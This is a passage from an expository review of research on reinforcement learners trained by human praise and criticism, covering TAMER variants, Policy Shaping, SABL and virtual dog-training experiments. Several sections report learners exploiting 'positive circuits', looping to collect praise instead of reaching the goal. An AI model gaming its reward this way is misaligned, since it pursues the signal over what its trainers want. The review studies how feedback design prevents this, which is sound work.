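*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a more recent descendant of TAMER, deals directly with changing standards. It used recordings of 50 people who rated learners on a continuous scale from −1 to +1 in three visual games, for five or ten minutes each. The same person often gave very different ratings to near-identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen attribute this to rising expectations, but lapses of attention or differences that the image software missed could produce much the same scatter.

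Their method discards the absolute ratings and compares only behaviour from the same five seconds. Each five-second window holds ten short clips, which make 45 pairs, and the model learns which clip in each pair the trainer rated higher. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. Suppose a trainer rates two clips 0.8 and 0.6 early on, then rates similar clips 0.1 and −0.1 later. A model trained to predict ratings would have conflicting targets for similar behaviour, but the order within each pair is the same, so a model trained on pairs would have consistent data.

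With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this approach beat direct prediction of the ratings in all three games, and removing the five-second windows made it worse. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than direct prediction in one game, apparently because some people's ratings were too noisy. Combining the 50 separate models by vote on each pair gave the best results in all three games, and in two of them it beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

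Ji and Chen keep TAMER's idea of modelling the trainer but use a longer horizon. After the person leaves, an ordinary reinforcement learner treats the model's output as reward and tries to maximize the total over time.

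## Maximising human feedback as reward: the positive circuits experiments

TAMER predicts how the trainer will judge each action, without considering later feedback. A learner could instead treat these predictions as rewards and maximise their discounted total over time. That total would be its learning objective, while the task objective would still be whatever the trainer wants, such as reaching a goal quickly. From 2012 onwards, Knox and Stone ran a series of experiments on how far ahead a learner can look before pursuing the learning objective no longer achieves the task objective.

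The positive circuits experiments started from a pattern that Knox and Stone were the first to point out, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). Every earlier project that learned from praise and criticism had discounted the future more heavily than programmers usually do. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, Sophie's was 0.75, and two other projects used 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its learner acted every 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second later counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. Knox and Stone suspected that the pattern arose because people tend to praise more than they criticise.

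### How praise keeps a learner from its goal

To check the habit, they added up the signals that 46 people had given TAMER learners in earlier experiments, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Forty-five people gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris learners performed badly, clearing fewer than ten lines a game, but their trainers still praised more than they criticised.

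Because people give so much praise, a task will probably contain at least one positive reward cycle, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. These circuits do the most harm in episodic tasks, which end when the learner reaches the goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise.

Suppose a loop brings an average of 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, repeating it forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

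If one press of the praise key counts as +1, the trainer would have to press it about fifty times at the goal to make arriving there as attractive as staying in the loop. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 5, and to a myopic learner it is worth 0.5. At γ = 1 its value is infinite, so no amount of praise at the goal can match it.

### Nineteen models of Mountain Car trainers

In the first test, Knox and Stone used old recordings of the 19 Mountain Car trainers to fit a model that predicted each trainer's feedback, then froze the models. For each model, a version of Sarsa that searched up to three steps ahead learned for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, with the model's predictions as its only reward. An episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

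In the last 500 episodes, performance was worse at higher discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car used up its 400 steps in every episode. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Predicted feedback per episode rose with the discount factor, and for every model it was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained at γ = 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit until time ran out. The cars at this setting had driven well early in training and then deteriorated quickly, as one would expect if the learner was getting better at collecting predicted positive feedback.

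However, the 19 trainers had taught myopic learners. None of them had seen a car circle to collect positive feedback, and Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the learner they are teaching. A trainer who saw the circling might have stopped rewarding it.

### Live training in a maze

The next experiment gave trainers that chance. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot made one move about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and could press faster to send a stronger signal. Each person's robot had a randomly chosen discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The session stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

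The robot ran an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER, because it combines TAMER's model of the trainer with value iteration, a standard planning method. The programmers gave it a map, so it knew where each move led but not which moves the trainer would like. It did three things in parallel:

1. It kept updating Ĥ(s, a), the feedback it expected for each move from each square. Unlike the original TAMER, it counted silence as zero.
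2. Every 20 milliseconds it went through all 30 squares and set V(s) to the highest value, over the available moves, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ × V(next square).
3. When it was time to move, it took the move with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γ × V(next square).

This is about 40 sweeps of the maze per move, so the plan incorporated new feedback within a few moves. The robot therefore behaved close to optimally under its learning objective, so differences between the groups reflect the objective rather than a failure to optimise it.

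Forty-two trainers remained after exclusions, mostly for logging errors or too little feedback. The published significance tests imply that all 10 robots at γ = 0 reached the water five times, as did 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The groups were small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

Trainers adapted their feedback to γ. At γ = 0 every trainer gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more criticism than praise. One person training a robot at 0.9 said it hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. But most trainers didn't adapt enough to avoid positive circuits. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 models still contained at least one, including half of the models from people who had mostly criticised. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits had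 all given less than 0.63 points of praise for every point of criticism.

In each group, the robots that never reached the water had also received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than the robots that did. If trainers had only been reacting to what they saw, the failing robots should have received more criticism relative to praise. The positive circuit explains the opposite result, since a generous trainer makes staying away from the water more rewarding.

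### Sending the robot back to the start

A designer could get rid of positive circuits by shifting every signal below zero, so that the learner always gains by ending the episode. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every ending is a success. If the maze also contained a pit, the robot would jump into it to end the episode.

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone made the task continuing instead. The robot's planner treated reaching the water as a move back to the starting square, so arriving led to further opportunities for praise. For the dog on the garden path, this is like someone carrying it back to tile 1 whenever it enters the house. Walking in then earns 8 every four steps, an average of 2 per step, while pacing earns only 0.5 per step, so the dog keeps walking in.

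The change also cancels the effect of a general surplus of praise. Suppose a trainer adds 0.5 to every signal whatever the robot does, and γ is 0.99. In the episodic maze, this surplus adds 50 to the return of a robot that never reaches the goal, but only 50 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹), or about 8.7, to the return of one that takes the shortest route. The surplus therefore favours never finishing by about 41. In the continuing maze it adds 50 either way, so it can't affect the choice of route. A loop can still earn a higher return than the route to the goal if it brings more feedback per step, but no longer just by lasting longer.

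Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this change and had 107 usable sessions. Success rates no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99, and the link between praise and failure disappeared. The table shows results for the three highest discount factors, along with those from a later test in which an obstacle blocked the best route.

| Discount factor | Reached the water five times | Of these, reached it with the route blocked |
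| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 19 of 23 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 12 of 23 | 1 of 12 |

The drop at γ = 1 is expected because, without discounting, any repeated route with positive feedback has an infinite total, so the planner has no sound way to rank the routes. Knox and Stone describe the robots at γ = 0.99 as the first far-sighted learners that people had successfully trained with live feedback.

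### What the robot gained by looking ahead

Myopic robots learned the route about as well as far-sighted ones, but far-sightedness is justified by how the robots performed when the route was blocked. No robot with a discount factor below 0.9 found its way round the obstacle within 100 steps, while almost half of those with a discount factor of 0.99 did.

In another test, the successful robots started from each of ten squares that were not on the best route. Of the 19 robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten squares, and robots trained with lower discount factors did so less often. This evidence is weaker, because robots with higher discount factors may have visited more of those squares during training and received feedback there. The benefit was also limited, since 10 of the 19 robots trained at 0.99 failed to find another way when the route was blocked.

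These results suggest that human feedback can convey a goal even when the trainer mostly comments on individual moves. But VI-TAMER could plan over the whole maze many times a second only because the maze is tiny.

### When the learner can't plan over everything

In a larger task, a learner has to concentrate its computation on situations it can reach soon. Knox and Stone tested a version of the algorithm, called aVI-TAMER, that did this. Before each move, it simulated sequences of up to 40 moves from its current square and updated only the values of the moves in those sequences.

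The problem returned even in the continuing maze. With γ at 0.99 for both, VI-TAMER robots took an average of 93 steps to first reach the water, while aVI-TAMER robots took 272. Significantly fewer aVI-TAMER robots reached it ten times. Overall, aVI-TAMER was not clearly more successful in the continuing task than in the episodic one.

Knox and Stone again attribute this to the surplus of praise. All values start at zero, and praise raises the values of the squares near the robot. Distant squares, including the one with the water, stay at zero because the robot hasn't considered them. The robot therefore stays near the familiar squares, which have higher values. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water, since the robot never makes any.

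The new version also made far fewer updates per move, a median of 589 against 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt this matters much, because quadrupling the updates would extend its exhaustive search by less than one move. They also considered setting all initial predictions high, which would make unfamiliar squares attractive. But the robot would then wander through the whole maze against its trainer's wishes and seem unable to learn. They suggest that starting from a realistic estimate of average feedback might work better, but did not test it.

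Knox and Stone found a similar result when they reran their analysis of the Mountain Car models as a continuing task, again with an algorithm that concentrated on nearby states. At γ = 0.99, the cars reached the hilltop about 153 steps sooner on average than in the episodic version, but performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

A final experiment put a pit in the maze, closer to the start than the water. Constant criticism no longer worked as a strategy in the episodic version, because it drove the robot to the quickest way out, which was now the pit. VI-TAMER robots still did significantly better in the continuing maze than in the episodic one on all three measures of success. The locally focused robots again learned more slowly than VI-TAMER robots in the continuing maze, though the difference in how many reached the water ten times was no longer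 significant.

In the episodic maze with the pit, aVI-TAMER reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. When the learning objective is wrong, a learner that is worse at maximising it can serve the trainer better. A designer who tests only a weak learner could therefore conclude that the feedback is safe to maximise, and discover the circuits after switching to a better planner.

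For practical applications, Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning. They see far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as the more promising direction for research.

### An arm with no finish line

The project with the 5-millisecond steps successfully treated feedback as ordinary reward. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained a simulated robotic arm to respond to electrical signals from a person's muscles. They recorded the signals from one able-bodied volunteer, who reached out, relaxed or pulled back an arm at ten-second intervals. The learner had to turn the signals into elbow and wrist movements that matched the intended posture.

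A trainer watched a 3D image of the arm with the target posture superimposed and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5, with no keypress counting as zero. One component of the learner predicted future reward, and another adjusted the movements according to whether the results were better than predicted. The learner trained on each joint separately before controlling both. After 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the trainer's time, both joints followed their targets for most of the test, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day.

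This is a small demonstration, with muscle signals from one person and no physical arm. But the task gave the learner no reason to avoid success, because the best way to keep receiving praise was to hold the right posture. Reaching the target posture did not end the task, and the recorded signals moved on to the next posture whatever the arm did, so the learner could not prolong a phase that brought more reward.

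The short time steps probably helped too. At γ = 0.99, reward loses half its value in about 69 steps, which is roughly a third of a second here, so in real time this learner was almost as short-sighted as TAMER. It had little to gain from moving away from the target and coming back for more praise, because a person could hardly respond in time.

### Ratings added to a game's own reward

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, had much longer steps and a larger group of trainers. Fifty adults with no relevant training rated learners in three visual games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. The trainer moved a mouse over a window to give a continuous rating, so that every step received a number. The program shifted these ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward:

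total reward = human rating + game reward

An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximised the total with a discount factor γ of 0.99. After ten minutes, a model of the trainer's ratings replaced the trainer, and training continued for another ten minutes.

In the two maze games, the success rate was up to 30% higher than for the same algorithm without human ratings, and the learner reached that algorithm's level in half the time. In bowling, the methods performed about equally. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games. GUIDE treats feedback as reward, while Deep TAMER reads it myopically, but GUIDE also received the game's reward, while Deep TAMER was trained only on human feedback. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from each difference.

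The game's reward also protected GUIDE from positive circuits. In both mazes the learner lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for reaching its target. The trainers' ratings, which Ji and Chen later reused, ran from −1 to +1. If the program added them to the game's reward without scaling them, even constant top ratings could only bring a step's total up to zero. The learner could then never gain points by looping, and the 10 points for reaching the target always favoured finishing.

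This is close to the shift below zero that Knox and Stone rejected, and it depends on the same knowledge. The only way to end an attempt early was to succeed, so the designers could safely penalise every step. As on the garden path, a time limit (here 15 seconds) would not have been enough alone. Bowling was safe because every game had exactly ten rolls, so the learner could not extend it.

With the 2025 method of Ji and Chen, training continues for longer after the trainer leaves, 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the mazes. Its paired comparisons also remove the surplus of praise from the data. The model's probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

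exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r is the predicted reward of a clip. Adding 0.5 to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so a cheerful trainer and a stern one who rank the clips alike produce the same training data. The comparisons don't determine where zero lies, however. In an episodic task the designer still has to set that level, because a model whose outputs are all slightly too high would again make it profitable to put off finishing.

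*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) belongs to a line of work that gives up moment-to-moment feedback. Eight people rated whole stretches of behaviour after the fact. The researchers fitted five reward models to each person's ratings and trained a separate learner on each model. People often gave different ratings to stretches with similar game scores, so they were judging something the score left out. Rating a whole stretch also lets a person mark down a learner that went in circles, even if many of its steps looked like progress.

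## Policy Shaping and SABL: feedback and silence as evidence of what the trainer wants

Policy Shaping and SABL avoid positive reward cycles by treating feedback as labels. Both start from assumptions about how often a trainer praises right and wrong actions, and infer from the feedback which action the trainer probably wants. Policy Shaping ignores silence, as TAMER does, while SABL also uses silence as evidence for or against an action, depending on the trainer's habits.

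### Counting right and wrong labels

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that the trainer knows the right action but that noise turns some labels into their opposite. The trainer's consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. If d is the number of "right" labels an action has received in a given state, minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

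C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, a surplus of one label gives a probability of 80%, and a surplus of two gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. The probability stays at 50% if the labels cancel out, or if C is 0.5 and they carry no information. Policy Shaping's algorithm, Advise, also assumes each state has only one right action, so praise for one action lowers the probability that the others are right.

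The learner also receives the task's own reward. It learns from this reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action and can therefore estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the dog on tile 3 can only step forward or back, and its own experience gives stepping forward a 30% chance of being best. Two "right" labels for stepping forward, taken alone, give it a 94% chance. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for forward and 0.7 × 0.06 for back, so the dog steps forward with a probability of about 87%. Bahrpeyma classes Policy Shaping as guidance on the policy because the labels change the choice of action and leave the reward alone.

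Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose feedback was based on a handmade list of correct actions. They compared it with three methods that turn each label into a positive or negative number. Reward shaping adds the number to the task reward. Action Biasing adds it to an action's estimated value only when the learner is choosing, and Control Sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. The table shows how much each method gained over learning without a trainer in 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

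| Method | Pac-Man, every action labelled correctly | Frogger, every action labelled correctly | Pac-Man, half labelled, C = 0.8 | Frogger, half labelled, C = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Advise did best in three of these four tests. In Pac-Man with only 55% of the labels correct, Advise did about as well as a learner with no trainer, and the other methods did worse. The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it had the true value of C and the simulated trainer made exactly the kind of random errors that Advise's formula describes.

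Reward shaping also caused learners to repeat the same moves in loops. When labels were rare or unreliable, the Frogger learner could circle forever if each label was worth more than 1 point, even though crossing the road was worth 500. In Pac-Man, the learner went back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close.

A designer will rarely know C. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 made the feedback almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games but is risky, because one mistaken "wrong" label then rules out the right action until another label cancels the mistake.

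### People against a simulated trainer

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A learner then played 1,000 games using these labels, with C set to 0.7. Everyone judged the same actions, so differences in the learner's average score reflect differences in the labels.

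| Source of labels | Score on one board | Score on another board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated trainer, which Cederborg and colleagues had not expected. The simulated trainer labelled departures from one way of winning as wrong, while people could approve of several ways. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by subtracting 10 points for every correct action but one, so that each state had a single best action. The result is good evidence that people's labels are useful, but it doesn't show that people outperform a simulated trainer that labels every good move as right. The volunteers also watched recordings that stayed the same whatever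 they pressed, so they never saw Pac-Man improve and had no reason to raise their standards.

Repeated labels from one person may also be weaker evidence than the formula implies. The formula treats every label as independent evidence, but Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Telling them Pac-Man would interpret silence as approval made their labels less useful, while telling them it would interpret silence as disapproval made little difference. Cederborg and colleagues also tried counting each silence as a label. Counting it as "right" worked better than counting it as "wrong", even for people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

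People may naturally use silence as approval, or silence may have looked like approval only because Pac-Man was usually playing reasonably well. The recorded actions were better than random ones, so labelling all of them "right" also worked better than labelling all of them "wrong".

### What silence says about an action

*Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) describes a problem for a learner that records silence as zero. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps the learner should repeat the action, but it is worse than +1, so perhaps it should try something else. Which is right depends on when this particular trainer tends to stay silent.

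Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this into SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action fits the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right, or μ₋ if it seemed wrong. Otherwise the trainer praises or criticises it. This gives the following probabilities:

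| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

After each response, SABL multiplies its current probability for each possible target action by the matching entry and rescales. Praise is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, whatever the trainer's habits, which is 19 times at ε = 0.05. Those habits affect only how SABL interprets silence. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, SABL learns nothing from silence and updates its beliefs exactly as Advise does with C = 1 − ε.

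Now suppose a trainer is silent after 70% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones, including silences given by mistake. The dog on tile 3 starts with equal probabilities that the trainer wants it to go forward or back. It steps forward, and the trainer does nothing. The probability that forward is right rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%. A second silence after the same step raises it to 92%. If the trainer were instead silent after 20% of correct actions and 70% of wrong ones, the first silence would lower the probability to 22%.

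SABL needs to know these rates in advance. An extended version, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates them during training. If the explicit feedback has already made the right action clear in some states, the learner can check whether the trainer was silent there mostly after right actions or after wrong ones, and apply the answer elsewhere. In each state it picks the action with the highest score:

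α × (times praised − times criticised) + β × (times met with silence)

The weight β is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. I-SABL starts from a random policy, works out how plausible different silence rates would be if that policy were the target, and uses those plausibilities to set α and β. It then uses the scores to choose a new policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

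Neither version uses the strength of feedback. If the trainer responds several times to one action, only the last response counts, which lets the trainer correct a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, suggest that a stronger signal could mean the trainer is surer of their judgement, or just that they are frustrated.

### Four training strategies

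To find out how much trainers' habits differ, Loftin and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

Each training session was classified by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. A balanced trainer does both. A reward-focused trainer usually responds only to correct actions, and a punishment-focused trainer only to wrong ones. An inactive trainer seldom responds to either.

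| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Paid online workers' sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The volunteer figures come from 105 people, many of whom belonged to online dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring mistakes is a common method. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers didn't share this background, and they earned a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Their figures also leave out sessions in which the dog learned less than half the task. We therefore can't tell from these studies how common each strategy is among people in general. They show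 that silence can mean disapproval for many trainers, contrary to the interpretation of silence that worked best in the Pac-Man experiment.

The learner's appearance mattered less than Loftin and colleagues had expected. Workers who trained a robot, a snake or an arrow didn't differ significantly in strategy from those who trained a dog. When the dog cried out at punishment, 24% of trainers were reward-focused, compared with 10–14% when it was silent, but this difference wasn't significant either.

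The explicit feedback was mostly accurate. Volunteers gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time, and workers training the dog or robot did so about 3.4% of the time. Both rates are far below the 30% that Cederborg and colleagues assumed, although seeing which way a rat is coming from is easier than judging a move in Pac-Man.

### How much the learner gains from silence

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treat feedback as a numerical reward and average it. One ignored silence, like TAMER, and the other counted it as zero, like Cobot. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others, and needed significantly fewer steps.

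This gap may come partly from how the learners counted signals. The reward-based learners added up every response to an action, so a burst of mistaken presses took longer to outweigh. Silence can't explain the gap, because SABL assumed a balanced trainer in this study and therefore ignored silence. Positive reward cycles can't explain it either, because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared.

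The second volunteer study, mostly with experienced dog trainers, is a better test of the value of silence because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL also learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps, but the two were about equally fast at learning half or three-quarters of it. This fits the method, because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what silence means. Only 26 people completed a session, and most were the kind of trainer the method should help most.

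Loftin and colleagues then moved to a task with sequences of actions, using simulated trainers. The learner had to work out which of 48 squares in a grid was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid, if any, which gave 192 possible target policies. Praise for one step left is evidence for every goal that lies to the left, so the learner can infer a destination from feedback on single steps. A dog trained with TAMER cannot make this inference when someone blocks its path. But their method requires the designer to list the possible goals beforehand and work out the best route to each.

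The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

| Simulated trainer | SABL, ignoring silence | I-SABL | SABL, given the trainer's strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 46.7 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Reward-focused | 152.8 | 68.7 | 65.0 |
| Punishment-focused | 190.9 | 76.2 | 51.3 |

With reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers, I-SABL needed less than half as many steps as the learner that ignored silence. With the punishment-focused trainer, it also needed 15 explicit signals, compared with 37. When SABL assumed a punishment-focused trainer but had a reward-focused one, or the reverse, it did much worse than the learner that ignored silence and failed to learn the target policy in most runs.

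### Trainers who change their minds

Policy Shaping and SABL both assume that the trainer's label for an action does not depend on how the learner currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues point this out and report evidence that people's labels do depend on it. The side path from tile 3 shows how long the resulting error can last. If the trainer praises the wavering dog five times for taking it, Policy Shaping with C = 0.8 puts the probability that the side path is right at 99.9%. If the trainer later starts criticizing that choice, it takes five criticisms to bring the probability back to 50%.

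In Loftin and colleagues' first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of 15% of sessions, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One participant explained that they gave no feedback on early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, but punished the same mistakes later because by then it had learned what to do.

Recent work estimates the trainer's reliability but still treats it as fixed. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extended Advise to several trainers and estimated a separate C for each during learning. In a small Pac-Man game, a learner that always assumed C = 0.8 did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while one that estimated C did well throughout. Even a trainer with C = 0.2 is useful if the learner's estimate of C is accurate, because reversing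 the labels makes them right 80% of the time. When the true value was 0.8, however, the learner that assumed 0.8 did best.

Erskine and colleagues also had the learner ask, after each game, for feedback on the actions it was least sure about, which reduces the need to interpret silence. They tested this in a type 1 diabetes simulator, with four simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. For a virtual adult patient, blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones.

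The trainers were all simulated, and they never raised their standards. If a person praised the side path early on and criticised it later, this method would count the change as inconsistency. The learner might then give less weight to all of that person's labels, including the consistent ones.

A trainer's silence can also reflect the learner's progress. *Teaching is a Process*, a 2026 framework for how people teach robots, lists withholding as one of five kinds of teaching signal and describes it as a deliberate choice to stand back, either to make the robot more independent or to test whether it has learned. A trainer who ignores a beginner's mistakes and later stands back from a competent learner is silent for two different reasons. I-SABL estimates one pair of silence rates for the whole session, so if most of the silences come late and follow correct actions, it could treat the early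 silences as approval of the mistakes.

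## Training virtual dogs: are rewards incentives or messages?

Policy Shaping and SABL assume that trainers use praise to mark correct actions. The rival view is that trainers offer praise as an incentive and expect the learner to try to get more of it. Ho and colleagues compared the two views in seven experiments with more than 700 people. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) is a first version of this work and covers two of the experiments.

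The test relies on positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that give the learner a net positive reward. A trainer who uses incentives has to remove any loop that yields more reward than finishing the task, while a trainer who marks actions as right or wrong can ignore loops. So if people create loops and leave them in place, they are either not using incentives or using them badly.

### The path and the garden

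The trainer teaches a cartoon dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are garden, which the dog must stay out of. The target policy from the start is up, up, right, right.

Suppose the dog goes up, up and right, then turns down through two garden tiles and left, back to where it started. A trainer who gives +0.5 for each correct step and −0.5 for each wrong one will praise the three steps on the path, scold the two into the garden tiles, and praise the last step for leaving the garden. The loop gives the dog a net reward of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. To prevent a net gain, the trainer would have to make each scolding at least twice as strong as each praise. If the dog has ten steps, it can walk the loop once and still reach the house.

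Ho and colleagues chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking. That choice should, if anything, favour the incentive view.

### Thirty-nine people rate single steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 online workers each trained a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog took one step, and together they covered every possible step from every tile. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −1 and +1. Its evenly spaced labels were a mild shock, a scolding, no response, praise and a few treats.

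Afterwards, the trainers said which sequences of feedback they thought a dog would prefer to no feedback. Thirty-five of the 39 thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, the mix of signals in the loop above. Ho and colleagues counted a loop through the garden as a positive reward cycle only if the trainer's own answers implied that a dog would prefer the loop's feedback to none. Pacing between two path tiles counted only if both steps earned a positive response. By these standards, 36 of the 39 trainers had created at least one positive reward cycle. The six-step loop earned +1.20 on average.

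Knox and Stone had linked such cycles to trainers giving more praise than punishment, but these trainers' responses averaged −0.03 over all the steps, which is not significantly different from zero. The loops still earned a net positive reward because a dog that chooses its own route can take mostly praised steps and avoid most of the punished ones. Correcting for generosity by subtracting each trainer's average response from their feedback would therefore have done little to remove the problem.

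The trainers did not all follow the same scheme. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar responses, found two large groups:

| Group | Trainers | Typical feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-signalling | 15 | Praise for correct steps, punishment for wrong ones |
| Tile-rewarding | 16 | Praise for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction |
| Smaller groups | 8 | Mixed |

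The group sizes depend somewhat on the method. The 2015 analysis measured similarity differently and put 17, 17 and 5 people in the three rows. It also found one trainer whose feedback would have suited a learner that maximises reward.

A slider that runs from shocks to "good dog" might mix incentives, such as treats and shocks, with messages, such as praise and scolding. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, nothing, rub, biscuit) and 40 used a purely verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, nothing, praise, strong praise). Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. The two groups seem to have used imaginary treats and imaginary praise in much the same way. The experiment can't show whether this would hold with real treats and a hungry dog.

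### A dog that improves on schedule

Feedback on single steps by 24 unfamiliar dogs can't show how a trainer's feedback changes as one dog learns. A trainer who uses incentives might praise a beginner generously and then withdraw the praise once the dog knows the route. In Experiment 2, people therefore trained one dog over several "game days". The dog followed a script: it moved at random at first, improved regardless of what the trainer did, walked the route perfectly for some days, and then took the six-step loop. In Experiment 2a, every trainer rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback, so they seem not to have noticed that its behavior was scripted.

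| Dog's history before the loop | Trainers | Average total for the loop | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (single steps, Experiment 1a) | 39 | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| Two perfect days (Experiment 2a) | 37 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| Seven perfect days (Experiment 2b) | 41 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

After two perfect days, 24 of the 37 trainers still gave feedback that made the loop a net positive reward. After seven, the loop's average value was no longer distinguishable from zero. Trainers also gave weaker praise for the correct steps leading to the house, but it was still about +0.43 on the day of the loop, slightly below a "good dog".

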